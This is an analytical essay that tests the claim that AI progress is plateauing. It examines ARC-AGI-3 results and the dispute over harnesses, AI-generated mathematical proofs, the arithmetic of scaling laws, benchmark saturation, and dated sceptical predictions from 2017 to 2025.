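If people need 20 actions to solve a level, a system that needs 40 scores 0.25 and one that needs 200 scores 0.01. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a system doesn't solve levels or that it uses far more actions than people to solve them.

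The human baseline is the median among people who completed the level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on tests with about 500 members of the public. It excludes people who gave up, so it is a fairly demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the environments means that at least some people can solve each one, not that a typical person would score 100%.

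The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize then examined 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and traced their failures to three recurring errors. Both models still scored below 1%. On 3 September, six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

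### The dispute over harnesses

The conditions differed in the harness, the software around the model. In these games, the harness determines what information the model still has when it makes its next move.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model choose what to record in its notes. In July OpenAI complained that the harness handicapped its models by discarding the private reasoning they produce before each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh every time. Sol could still see past moves and brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest entries too. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about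 a sixth as much generated text.

In September ARC Prize added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which allows such features. It now reports both scores.

| Model and date | Standard harness | Provider's own context management | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026, unpublished games | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
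| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

Under the Standard harness, a model remembers its earlier thinking only through the notes it keeps, so its score depends on both how well it plays and how well it takes notes. This harness treats every company alike, so it is the right basis for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model plays when it can remember its own thinking, as it would in the company's products. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone.

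Comparing scores from different harnesses overstates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than at full effort in the Standard harness.

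But TNW's headline overstates the case. Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, so most of the gain from there to 99.9% must come from the newer model, unless the public games are much harder than the others. The adapter keeps and condenses what the model has already produced, and ARC Prize's description of it mentions no hints about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports the objection that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rivals. That objection is weaker now that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has reached 97.5% with an adapter.

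The Standard scores still show a weakness. Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with no reasoning. Possibly a model that reasons in private leaves too much out of its notes, while one that can't has to write everything down. If so, the weakness is in choosing what to record for later use, which is part of any long task. Alexis Fox and co-authors won one of the December prizes for a system that addresses it. According to Faisal, the system keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and the model searches that record with code.

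### Human efficiency, and Marcus's symbols

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize staff had expected that even a system able to solve the games would explore far less efficiently than a person. Instead, leading models tended either to fail to work out a game or to play it in about as few actions as people do.

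This bears directly on the version of premise (2) based on Chollet's work, that systems trained by fitting patterns cannot efficiently learn tasks very different from their training examples. In these games, Astra learned from less experience than people did. However, this comparison counts only experience within the games, so it leaves out everything Astra encountered in training and everything people have learned since birth.

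In its notes, Astra tracked objects, positions and rules in a compressed notation that it made up for the game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a series of changes to the coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial, ARC Prize also let the model run code. Astra wrote a maze solver, programs for combat and for the patrols, and another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. People in the tests had no such tools, so that trial doesn't show how Astra compares with them.

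Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive and said it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see it build such models, but he did not accept the result as proof of AGI. He considers the robustness of this ability the key unknown. He expects Astra to perform best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how Astra works and had given early access to enthusiasts rather than sceptics.

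His vindication also weakens the wider sceptical argument. If deep learning lacked symbolic world models, and a system with a deep-learning model at its core now writes and uses them, then (4) no longer follows from (3) on Marcus's own terms. He can answer that Astra may contain components nobody outside OpenAI knows about, and that a notation for tidy puzzle games falls far short of a model of a kitchen or a company. ARC Prize itself concedes much of the second point, since its environments are fully predictable and have fixed goals.

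### Whether practice explains the gains

A model can have an advantage because it has seen the test itself or because it has trained on many similar problems, but only the first is cheating. The games used for scoring are hidden, so simple memorising is unlikely. However, commercial models run on the companies' own computers and receive the games during testing, which is why ARC Prize calls that set "semi-private".

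Entries in the December competition ran offline, so they could not send the hidden games back to anyone. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Faisal. A high score therefore does not require leaked games.

Practice on the same kind of puzzle is harder to rule out, and it almost certainly helped with the older grids. Programs store the colours as digits, and *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models matched digits to the right colours even though no one had mentioned colours. A model would be unlikely to do this unless ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. The 2025 competition winners trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%.

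Results from small and unusual systems also suggest that a good score on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles doesn't require much general ability. Such a score has therefore become weaker evidence of general ability, as skill at chess did after Deep Blue. In 2026, a network trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, barely more than the image classifier of 2012 had, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for the rule that describes the examples most briefly. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing on each. In May 2025, o3, a vastly more capable system in general, had scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, though not on the same set of puzzles.

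A commenter in intenex's thread on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, quotes Chollet as saying that he had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 "in about a year", depending on how explicitly developers targeted it. It took six months, and he concluded that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated and would surprise many people whose views come from earlier models. Given his condition, heavy targeting is one possible reason for the speed.

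Outsiders can't measure how much Astra was trained on similar games, because OpenAI has not published its training data. The best substitute is to look at a different type of game. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ends. The game isn't wholly unfamiliar, since the rules and cards of the first Slay the Spire have been widely available online for years. The result is modest evidence that these models' skill isn't limited to ARC Prize's format.

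Training on similar puzzles seems to explain part of the rise in scores on the grid puzzles and an unknown part of the rise on the games. But the result was not just recall, because Astra had to discover the exact rules of the hidden games during play, and it did.

### Questions nobody had answered

A system can't recall a stored answer to a math problem that is really unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, which was useful but didn't require it to solve the problems itself.

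Stronger results followed in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that certain points of a function, called its non-trivial zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to more than 66%, after an employee with no mathematical training asked it to try to prove the whole hypothesis. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) recount in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the model generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty copies of itself. People then condensed the argument and looked for gaps. An independent proof by a different method later gave the same bounds. The result has also passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

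In September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. This covers some versions of a million-dollar problem, but not the version without an outside force, which is the one most people mean. The proof passed a check by the Lean proof checker, but someone still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians care about, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. Independent review of the 166-page report was incomplete at the end of September. The origin of the ideas is also in dispute, because Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working towards the same result with AI systems of their own.

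OpenAI said at the time that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 further problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), which the company published on 6 October, presents 722 manuscripts. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors, so 722 is the number of claimed results. Manuscripts with Lean proofs mainly still need checks of their statements and of whether the results are new, while specialists need to read the others in full.

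Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* reports that two larger claims followed in late November, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and a proof by Claude of Valiant's conjecture. Valiant's conjecture, from 1979, is roughly that some easily described algebraic expressions have no short method of calculation. Накануне.RU's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how researchers from Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex body are enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, because a smaller copy can cover only one of its corners. A second system based on the same model translated the proof into Lean.

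Newspapers have tended to describe all of these as solved. Specialists would normally take many months to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and there are now too few people to read proofs. 안 (2026), in *[오그랲] 수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다*, a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, describes mathematicians using AI to understand proofs AI has produced. Other mathematicians have said they will not use AI in research. Until specialists have checked the more famous claims, the improved bound on the zeros is better evidence.

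That bound refutes the idea that language models can only return what people have already written. It does not show efficient learning, because the Navier–Stokes run generated about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person some 1,700 years to read at the speed LeCun assumed. Mathematics is also the kind of field in which Marcus expects these systems to do best. Its literature is enormous, and because a computer can check proofs, developers can reward correct ones during training. The run produced a new answer through a familiar kind of work. ARC-AGI-3 has new rules, but its problems are small. Success in both mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 does not guarantee success at a large problem in a field with little literature and no automatic way to check answers.

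Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a field or topic in optimisation or physical science and access to the literature, but suggested no ideas. Within weeks the agents produced more than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but some of the work may turn out to be wrong or already known. Most of the work was theory, which agents can often test by proof or calculation.

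Mathematicians also have to find questions worth asking. Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told Накануне.RU that neural networks have so far solved problems set by people, and that nobody yet knows whether they can formulate new ones. Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company and has an interest in the matter, told Globes that the mathematical tools Claude chose for Valiant's conjecture would never have occurred to a human mathematician. ARC Prize is designing ARC-AGI-4 around tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones, and hopes to release the test in the first quarter of 2027.

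## What a plateau is and how to tell one from diminishing returns

Premise (5) is that progress from these methods is levelling off. People who say AI has reached a plateau may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

| Claim | Name | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Each further unit of input buys less improvement | Diminishing returns | Results from models trained with different amounts of compute or data |
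| The best scores on a test are near its maximum | Saturation | Leading systems that the test can no longer tell apart, close to the highest attainable score |
| Systems improve less each year than they used to | Slowdown, or plateau if the rate falls towards zero | Several years of measurements on a scale whose top is still far away |
| No amount of further input would take systems past a certain level | Ceiling | Gains that shrink even as a percentage of the remaining error, while every input keeps growing |

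Diminishing returns and a slowdown are easy to confuse because both look like a flattening curve on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the amount of input for diminishing returns and dates for a slowdown. Premise (5) supports (6), the conclusion that advanced AI is not near, only if (5) means a slowdown or a ceiling.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. For a language model, this error is the one that pre-training reduces, averaged over a large amount of text.

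Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such laws to models with up to 1.5 billion weights. When model size and data grew along with compute, the error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. This held while compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. They found no sign that the trend was ending, but noted that it must flatten before the error reaches zero.

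It has to flatten because nobody can predict text perfectly. After "The bareheaded man needed a", a writer might choose "hat", "wig" or "scarf". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore included a fixed floor in the formula they fitted to more than 400 models:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the error that a perfect predictor would still make. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At a floor of 1.69, even a perfect predictor would typically give the right token a probability of about 18%.

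Hoffmann and colleagues used the law to question how developers were allocating their compute. Most large models of the time, including DeepMind's Gopher, had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The researchers trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text, using roughly the same compute. The last row of this table represents a hypothetical model of unlimited size.

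| Model | Weights | Tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Unlimited size | Infinite | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.94 |

Enlarging models without adding text would have reduced the error only to about 1.94. That limit came from the fixed amount of text, and more text lowered it, but someone who only enlarged models might have concluded that deep learning had reached its ceiling. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that returns diminish when either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows.

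The formula's constants are less certain than its shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the published values, so the near-tie in the last two rows is only an illustration. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counted the models' weights in three ways and got much the same law from each, though the counts differed by up to 15.2%.

The predicted errors of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 3%, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, reaching 67.5%. A small fall in average error can therefore accompany a large gain in ability. This is probably because most tokens are either easy for any decent model or unpredictable for all of them, so the average changes little when a model improves on the few that require knowledge or reasoning.

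For the same reason, the floor limits only how well anything can predict the next token of existing text, not how intelligent it can be. A model at the floor would predict the next line of a proof as well as the preceding text allows, which might take considerable mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning also trains models to complete tasks, a different goal on which E sets no limit.

### A million times the compute

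If a developer divides compute sensibly between size and data, the formula reduces to the simpler one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), where C is training compute:

error − floor = A × C^(−α)

The left side is the reducible error, the part that further training can remove. The constants A and α are not the same as in the longer formula. With an exponent of 0.05, the arithmetic is:

ten times the compute: 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, so the reducible error falls by about 11%

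half the reducible error: 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute

These returns diminish severely, but the exponent of 0.05 somewhat overstates how severely, because it comes from a law without a floor, which treats all of the error as reducible. The values that Hoffmann and colleagues published imply an exponent of about 0.15. At that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 90 times the compute.

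If compute grows fivefold every year, then even with the smaller exponent of 0.05, the reducible error falls each year to 5^(−0.05), or 92.3%, of the previous year's level.

| Year | Compute | Reducible error | Cut during the year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 92.3 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 25 | 85.1 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 125 | 78.6 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 625 | 72.5 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 66.9 | 7.7% |

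The fifth year's compute is 625 times the first year's, but it cuts the reducible error by the same percentage. At this rate the reducible error halves in just under nine years. Strong diminishing returns are therefore compatible with steady progress as long as the inputs keep growing at the same rate. If compute only doubled each year, the yearly cut would drop to 3.4%, and if compute stopped growing, the cut would drop to zero. A shortage of data or money could therefore cause a real slowdown even if the law had not changed. Better training methods would help offset this, since getting the same result from half the compute has the same effect as doubling the compute.

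Kaplan and colleagues published their exponent in January 2020, before GPT-3 existed. Returns were already diminishing this steeply while language models went from writing shaky paragraphs to proving theorems, so the fact that they still diminish is not evidence that anything has changed.

Higher training costs can also be a deliberate choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight minimises the error only for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer to spend more on training a smaller model because it costs less to run.

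Under the scaling law, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the reducible error, so a graph of that error against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A ceiling would bend the line. For example, successive tenfold increases might remove 11%, then 6%, then 2%, which ordinary diminishing returns would not explain. Researchers need to know the irreducible error to draw this line, but they can only estimate it from the same curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* also cautions that a scaling law is a local description of experiments, not a universal theorem. Extending it far beyond the measured range to predict either endless progress or a ceiling is guesswork.

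### Steady progress on a bounded score

Most reports of progress use test scores, which cannot exceed 100%. A common model of such scores is the logistic curve:

score = 100% / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system whose ability equals the test's difficulty gets half the questions right. Suppose ability rises by one unit every year and researchers use two tests, one with difficulty 0 and a harder one with difficulty 4.

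| Year | Ability | Easier test | Gain | Harder test | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | – | 0.2% | – |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 27% | 15 |

Ability rose by the same amount every year. But in year 6, a journalist using the easier test would wrongly report that progress had slowed to a third of its peak, and one using the harder test would wrongly report that it was accelerating sharply.

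One remedy is to convert each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On the easier test, this recovers the steady yearly increase of 1. In the last year, the share of wrong answers fell from 12% to 5%, a large improvement by most standards.

Converting scores to log-odds assumes that 100% is attainable. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 95%, and the log-odds will show a slowdown caused by the errors in the key.

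### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the models are indistinguishable but the score is still well short of that, they call it stagnated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the uncertainty of that gap:

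R = (best score − fifth-best score) / uncertainty of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gave an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high.

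Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests separated models better. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated uncertainty. They treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the comparison. Math-500, for example, was treated as having about 22 questions. With all 500, its index would be about 0.14, which they class as low. When they tested the effect of this choice, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same class. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

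The index also measures only how close the leading models' scores are at one moment. If five companies' models improved rapidly but kept similar scores, the index would still be high. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, had an index of 0.99 although the top scores were only about 79%. The researchers interpreted this as stagnation, but newer models may end it. They also said ARC-AGI had remained unsaturated, but the best models have since nearly mastered its second version.

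One test can stop separating models while another still does. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, scored within 1.3 points of one another on that test but were 9.1 points apart on a set of graduate-level science questions. Defects in a test can also flatten its scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some of SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks reject working programs.

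### More computation per answer

A reasoning model can also use more compute after training, by writing more tokens before it answers, so researchers can plot a second curve with the length of an attempt on the horizontal axis.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves at the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, allowing far more tokens than is usual for such tests and using compaction to keep long attempts going. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

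Two of the five main benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, consist of questions, and HealthBench is about medical conversations. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, TerminalBench of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Pro of tasks that involve changing real software. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the limit.

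| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

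TerminalBench's small gain doesn't indicate a plateau. Its usual limit was already generous, so the study raised it by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the new limit. HealthBench is much closer to a plateau, since raising its limit more than 600-fold added almost nothing.

Even that result depends on how the tokens are used. McFadyen and colleagues also calculated the effect of dividing the same number of tokens among ten shorter attempts. The share of HealthBench questions with at least one fairly good answer rose from 50% to 78%. This measure is optimistic, because someone would still have to pick out the good answer.

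The curves also changed from one generation of models to the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving relatively early, while later models generally kept improving up to higher token limits. One model's flat curve is therefore poor evidence about its successors, and a test with a low token limit can understate how much newer models have improved. However, FrontierMath contributed only twelve problems, so its curves are rough.

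In a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, two models' curves went flat for what seem to be opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently got stuck, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. To tell these cases apart, one has to look beyond the curve's shape to its height and to what the model was doing when it stopped improving.

### A wall inferred from MMLU-Pro

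Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argues from test scores that larger models alone will not lead to AGI. He plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve passes 90%, which he takes as a stand-in for AGI, and levels off near 95%. He calculates that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ operations, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than one beyond 10²⁷.

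The levelling off comes from the choice of curve. Every S-shaped curve has a top, and a test score must have one. Shukla reports that several other families of curves gave similar results, but the ones he names also level off, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Two points also cannot determine the height of the top, because an S-shaped curve has at least three adjustable numbers: its top, midpoint and steepness.

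The inputs are doubtful as well. He takes the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues and applies it to compute, but in their formula it applies to the number of weights, and the corresponding exponent for compute is about 0.15. He puts Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ operations, but Meta says it trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which at six operations per weight per token comes to about 6 × 10²⁴. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude 4.1, so the distance between his two points is largely a guess.

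His use of 90% on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI causes a further problem. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, the amount he assigns to Claude 4.1. If that score marked AGI, AI had reached it or nearly reached it by 2025, and the wall would come too late to matter. If it doesn't mark AGI, a curve that flattens above 90% shows little about how far away AGI is.

Going from 90% to 95% accuracy would take more than five times the compute, which Shukla also finds sobering, but it would halve the number of wrong answers. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, halving the reducible prediction error takes about 90 times the compute. The two kinds of error differ, so the comparison is loose, but needing five times the compute hardly suggests a plateau.

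Shukla's inference holds only in a weak form. More training compute would probably add few points on MMLU-Pro because few are left. This reflects both saturation of the test and the diminishing returns that scaling laws have described since 2020. His graph can't show a slowdown because its horizontal axis doesn't show dates. The test also sets the maximum score, so a curve that levels off near the top isn't evidence of a ceiling on ability. Shukla limits his claim to making models larger, and he expects improvements from other sources, including more computation when models answer questions.

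In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reports that the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He concludes that returns are diminishing. They may well be, but the smaller point gains are weak evidence for it, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. If the starting scores were 44% for the first gain and 88% for the second, the gains removed 29% and 30% of the wrong answers, which is about the same proportional improvement.

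## Announced slowdowns from 2017 to 2026 and what followed

Every year or two since 2017, critics and journalists have suggested that deep learning was slowing down or soon would. These dated predictions are easier to judge than a curve, because readers can compare them with what happened later. Critics and journalists meant different things by a slowdown, so each prediction needs to be checked against its specific claim.

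### One idea from 1986

MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) argued that nearly all of AI depended on back-propagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had described in a 1986 paper. It suggested that AI might be at the end of a revolution rather than the start, and that progress might plateau if researchers had already got almost everything they could out of back-propagation. It did not say when a plateau might come.

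The evidence was mostly examples of errors. One program captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth "The boy is holding a baseball bat". Changing a single pixel could make an image classifier fail. A deep-learning system might need 40 million pictures to learn to recognise a hot dog, while a two-year-old could learn to do so after seeing just one. Hinton complained that most conference papers presented minor variations on existing methods and didn't examine what those methods did badly.

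The article was right that the field depended on back-propagation, and the field still does. But the procedure's age was a poor guide to how much more it could do. Three months earlier, Google researchers had published the transformer, which developers also train by back-propagation. Hinton's candidate for the next big idea, a design he called capsules, never replaced the standard networks. The complaint about hot dogs holds up better, since language models also need far more examples than children do.

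A few months later, MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reported Marcus's list of ten limits and his warning that overselling could bring another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest like those of earlier decades. So far investors have done the opposite, putting $285.9 billion of private money into American AI in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026). Marcus gave no date for this risk, so the boom doesn't refute him, although eight years is a long time for a warning to go unfulfilled.

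### The price of a better ImageNet score

Thompson, Greenewald, Lee and colleagues made a much more exact projection in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021). In theory, they wrote, making a system k times better takes at least k⁴ times the computation. In practice, image recognition had needed about k⁹. Halving the error rate therefore took 2⁹, or 512, times the computation. If the trend in accuracy continued, the best ImageNet systems would be wrong 5% of the time by 2025, but training one would cost about $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. (This error rate counts only a program's first guess, so it is higher than the top-5 error used in the contest.)

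The projection held up well on its own terms. Its point was that nobody would pay the projected cost, and nobody did. CoCa, a Google model, reached an error of 9.0% in 2022, and published results improved only slightly over the next few years.

Cost was only part of the reason. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, so an error rate of 5% was hardly worth pursuing at any price. Researchers had mostly moved on to language models and harder tests, and so avoided the diminishing returns projected for that one task.

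### The wall of 2022

Marcus gave the sceptical view its best-known slogan in the title of *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). In the text, he wrote more cautiously that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and was perhaps approaching diminishing returns. His evidence was that models even larger than GPT-3 had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and toxic language. A Google paper had also concluded that larger models of this kind were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

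Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had tried GPT-3 on a story about someone who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, an old dungeon-exploration computer game, in which a program built from hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. He suspected the symbolic program won because the game generates a new dungeon every time, which leaves nothing to memorise.

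The essay's claims about reasoning and common sense were badly timed. Later the same month, the Chinchilla paper argued that the largest models had been trained on too little text for their size. That mistake, rather than a limit of the method, may have caused some of the faltering Marcus noticed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year after the essay, was much better at everyday reasoning. His explanation of the NetHack result is also weaker now that models can work out the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3.

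Marcus was closer to right about truthfulness, since later models still state falsehoods fluently. He was also right that scaling laws, unlike laws of physics, are observations that might stop holding. His opening example shows that optimists make bad predictions too. Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Marcus wrote six years later that it had not replaced a single radiologist.

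Marcus defended the essay in early 2025. Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, admitted that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. He also accepted that there had been one more huge advance since 2022, but said he had been agnostic about how many were left. Otherwise he claimed to have been right:

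- Adding data and compute to language models had not been enough by itself, and Microsoft's chief executive and other prominent figures now agreed.
- Developers had begun to combine neural networks with symbolic techniques, as he had recommended.
- No model that deserved the name GPT-5 had appeared, despite enormous spending.
- The newest systems still made up facts and reasoned badly about things like dates.
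- Several companies had reached about the same level and were competing on price.

The last of these is weak evidence of a wall, because rivals can stay level while all of them improve quickly. The fourth is true but hard to disprove, because he gave no error rate and the claim holds as long as any errors remain, however rare. The third was soon tested.

### Orion and GPT-5

In November 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI was disappointed with Orion, its next large model. The AI newsletter Obsolete quotes the report at length in *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* Some employees said the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and one thought Orion might not be better than earlier models at programming. They blamed a shortage of good new text and said that training on text written by older models had made Orion too similar to those models.

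Days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been among the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said everyone was now looking for the next thing. Obsolete points out that his new company had much less money than its competitors, so he also had an interest in taking this view.

These reports relied on unnamed employees, and OpenAI published no measurements that would show whether Orion had fallen short of the scaling law. Even if the law held, a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was to be expected. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the next increase at only about ten times. With the exponent of 0.15 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues'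 work, the first increase would cut the reducible error by 47% and the second by 29%.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, made it possible to compare the new model with GPT-4o, the older standard model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

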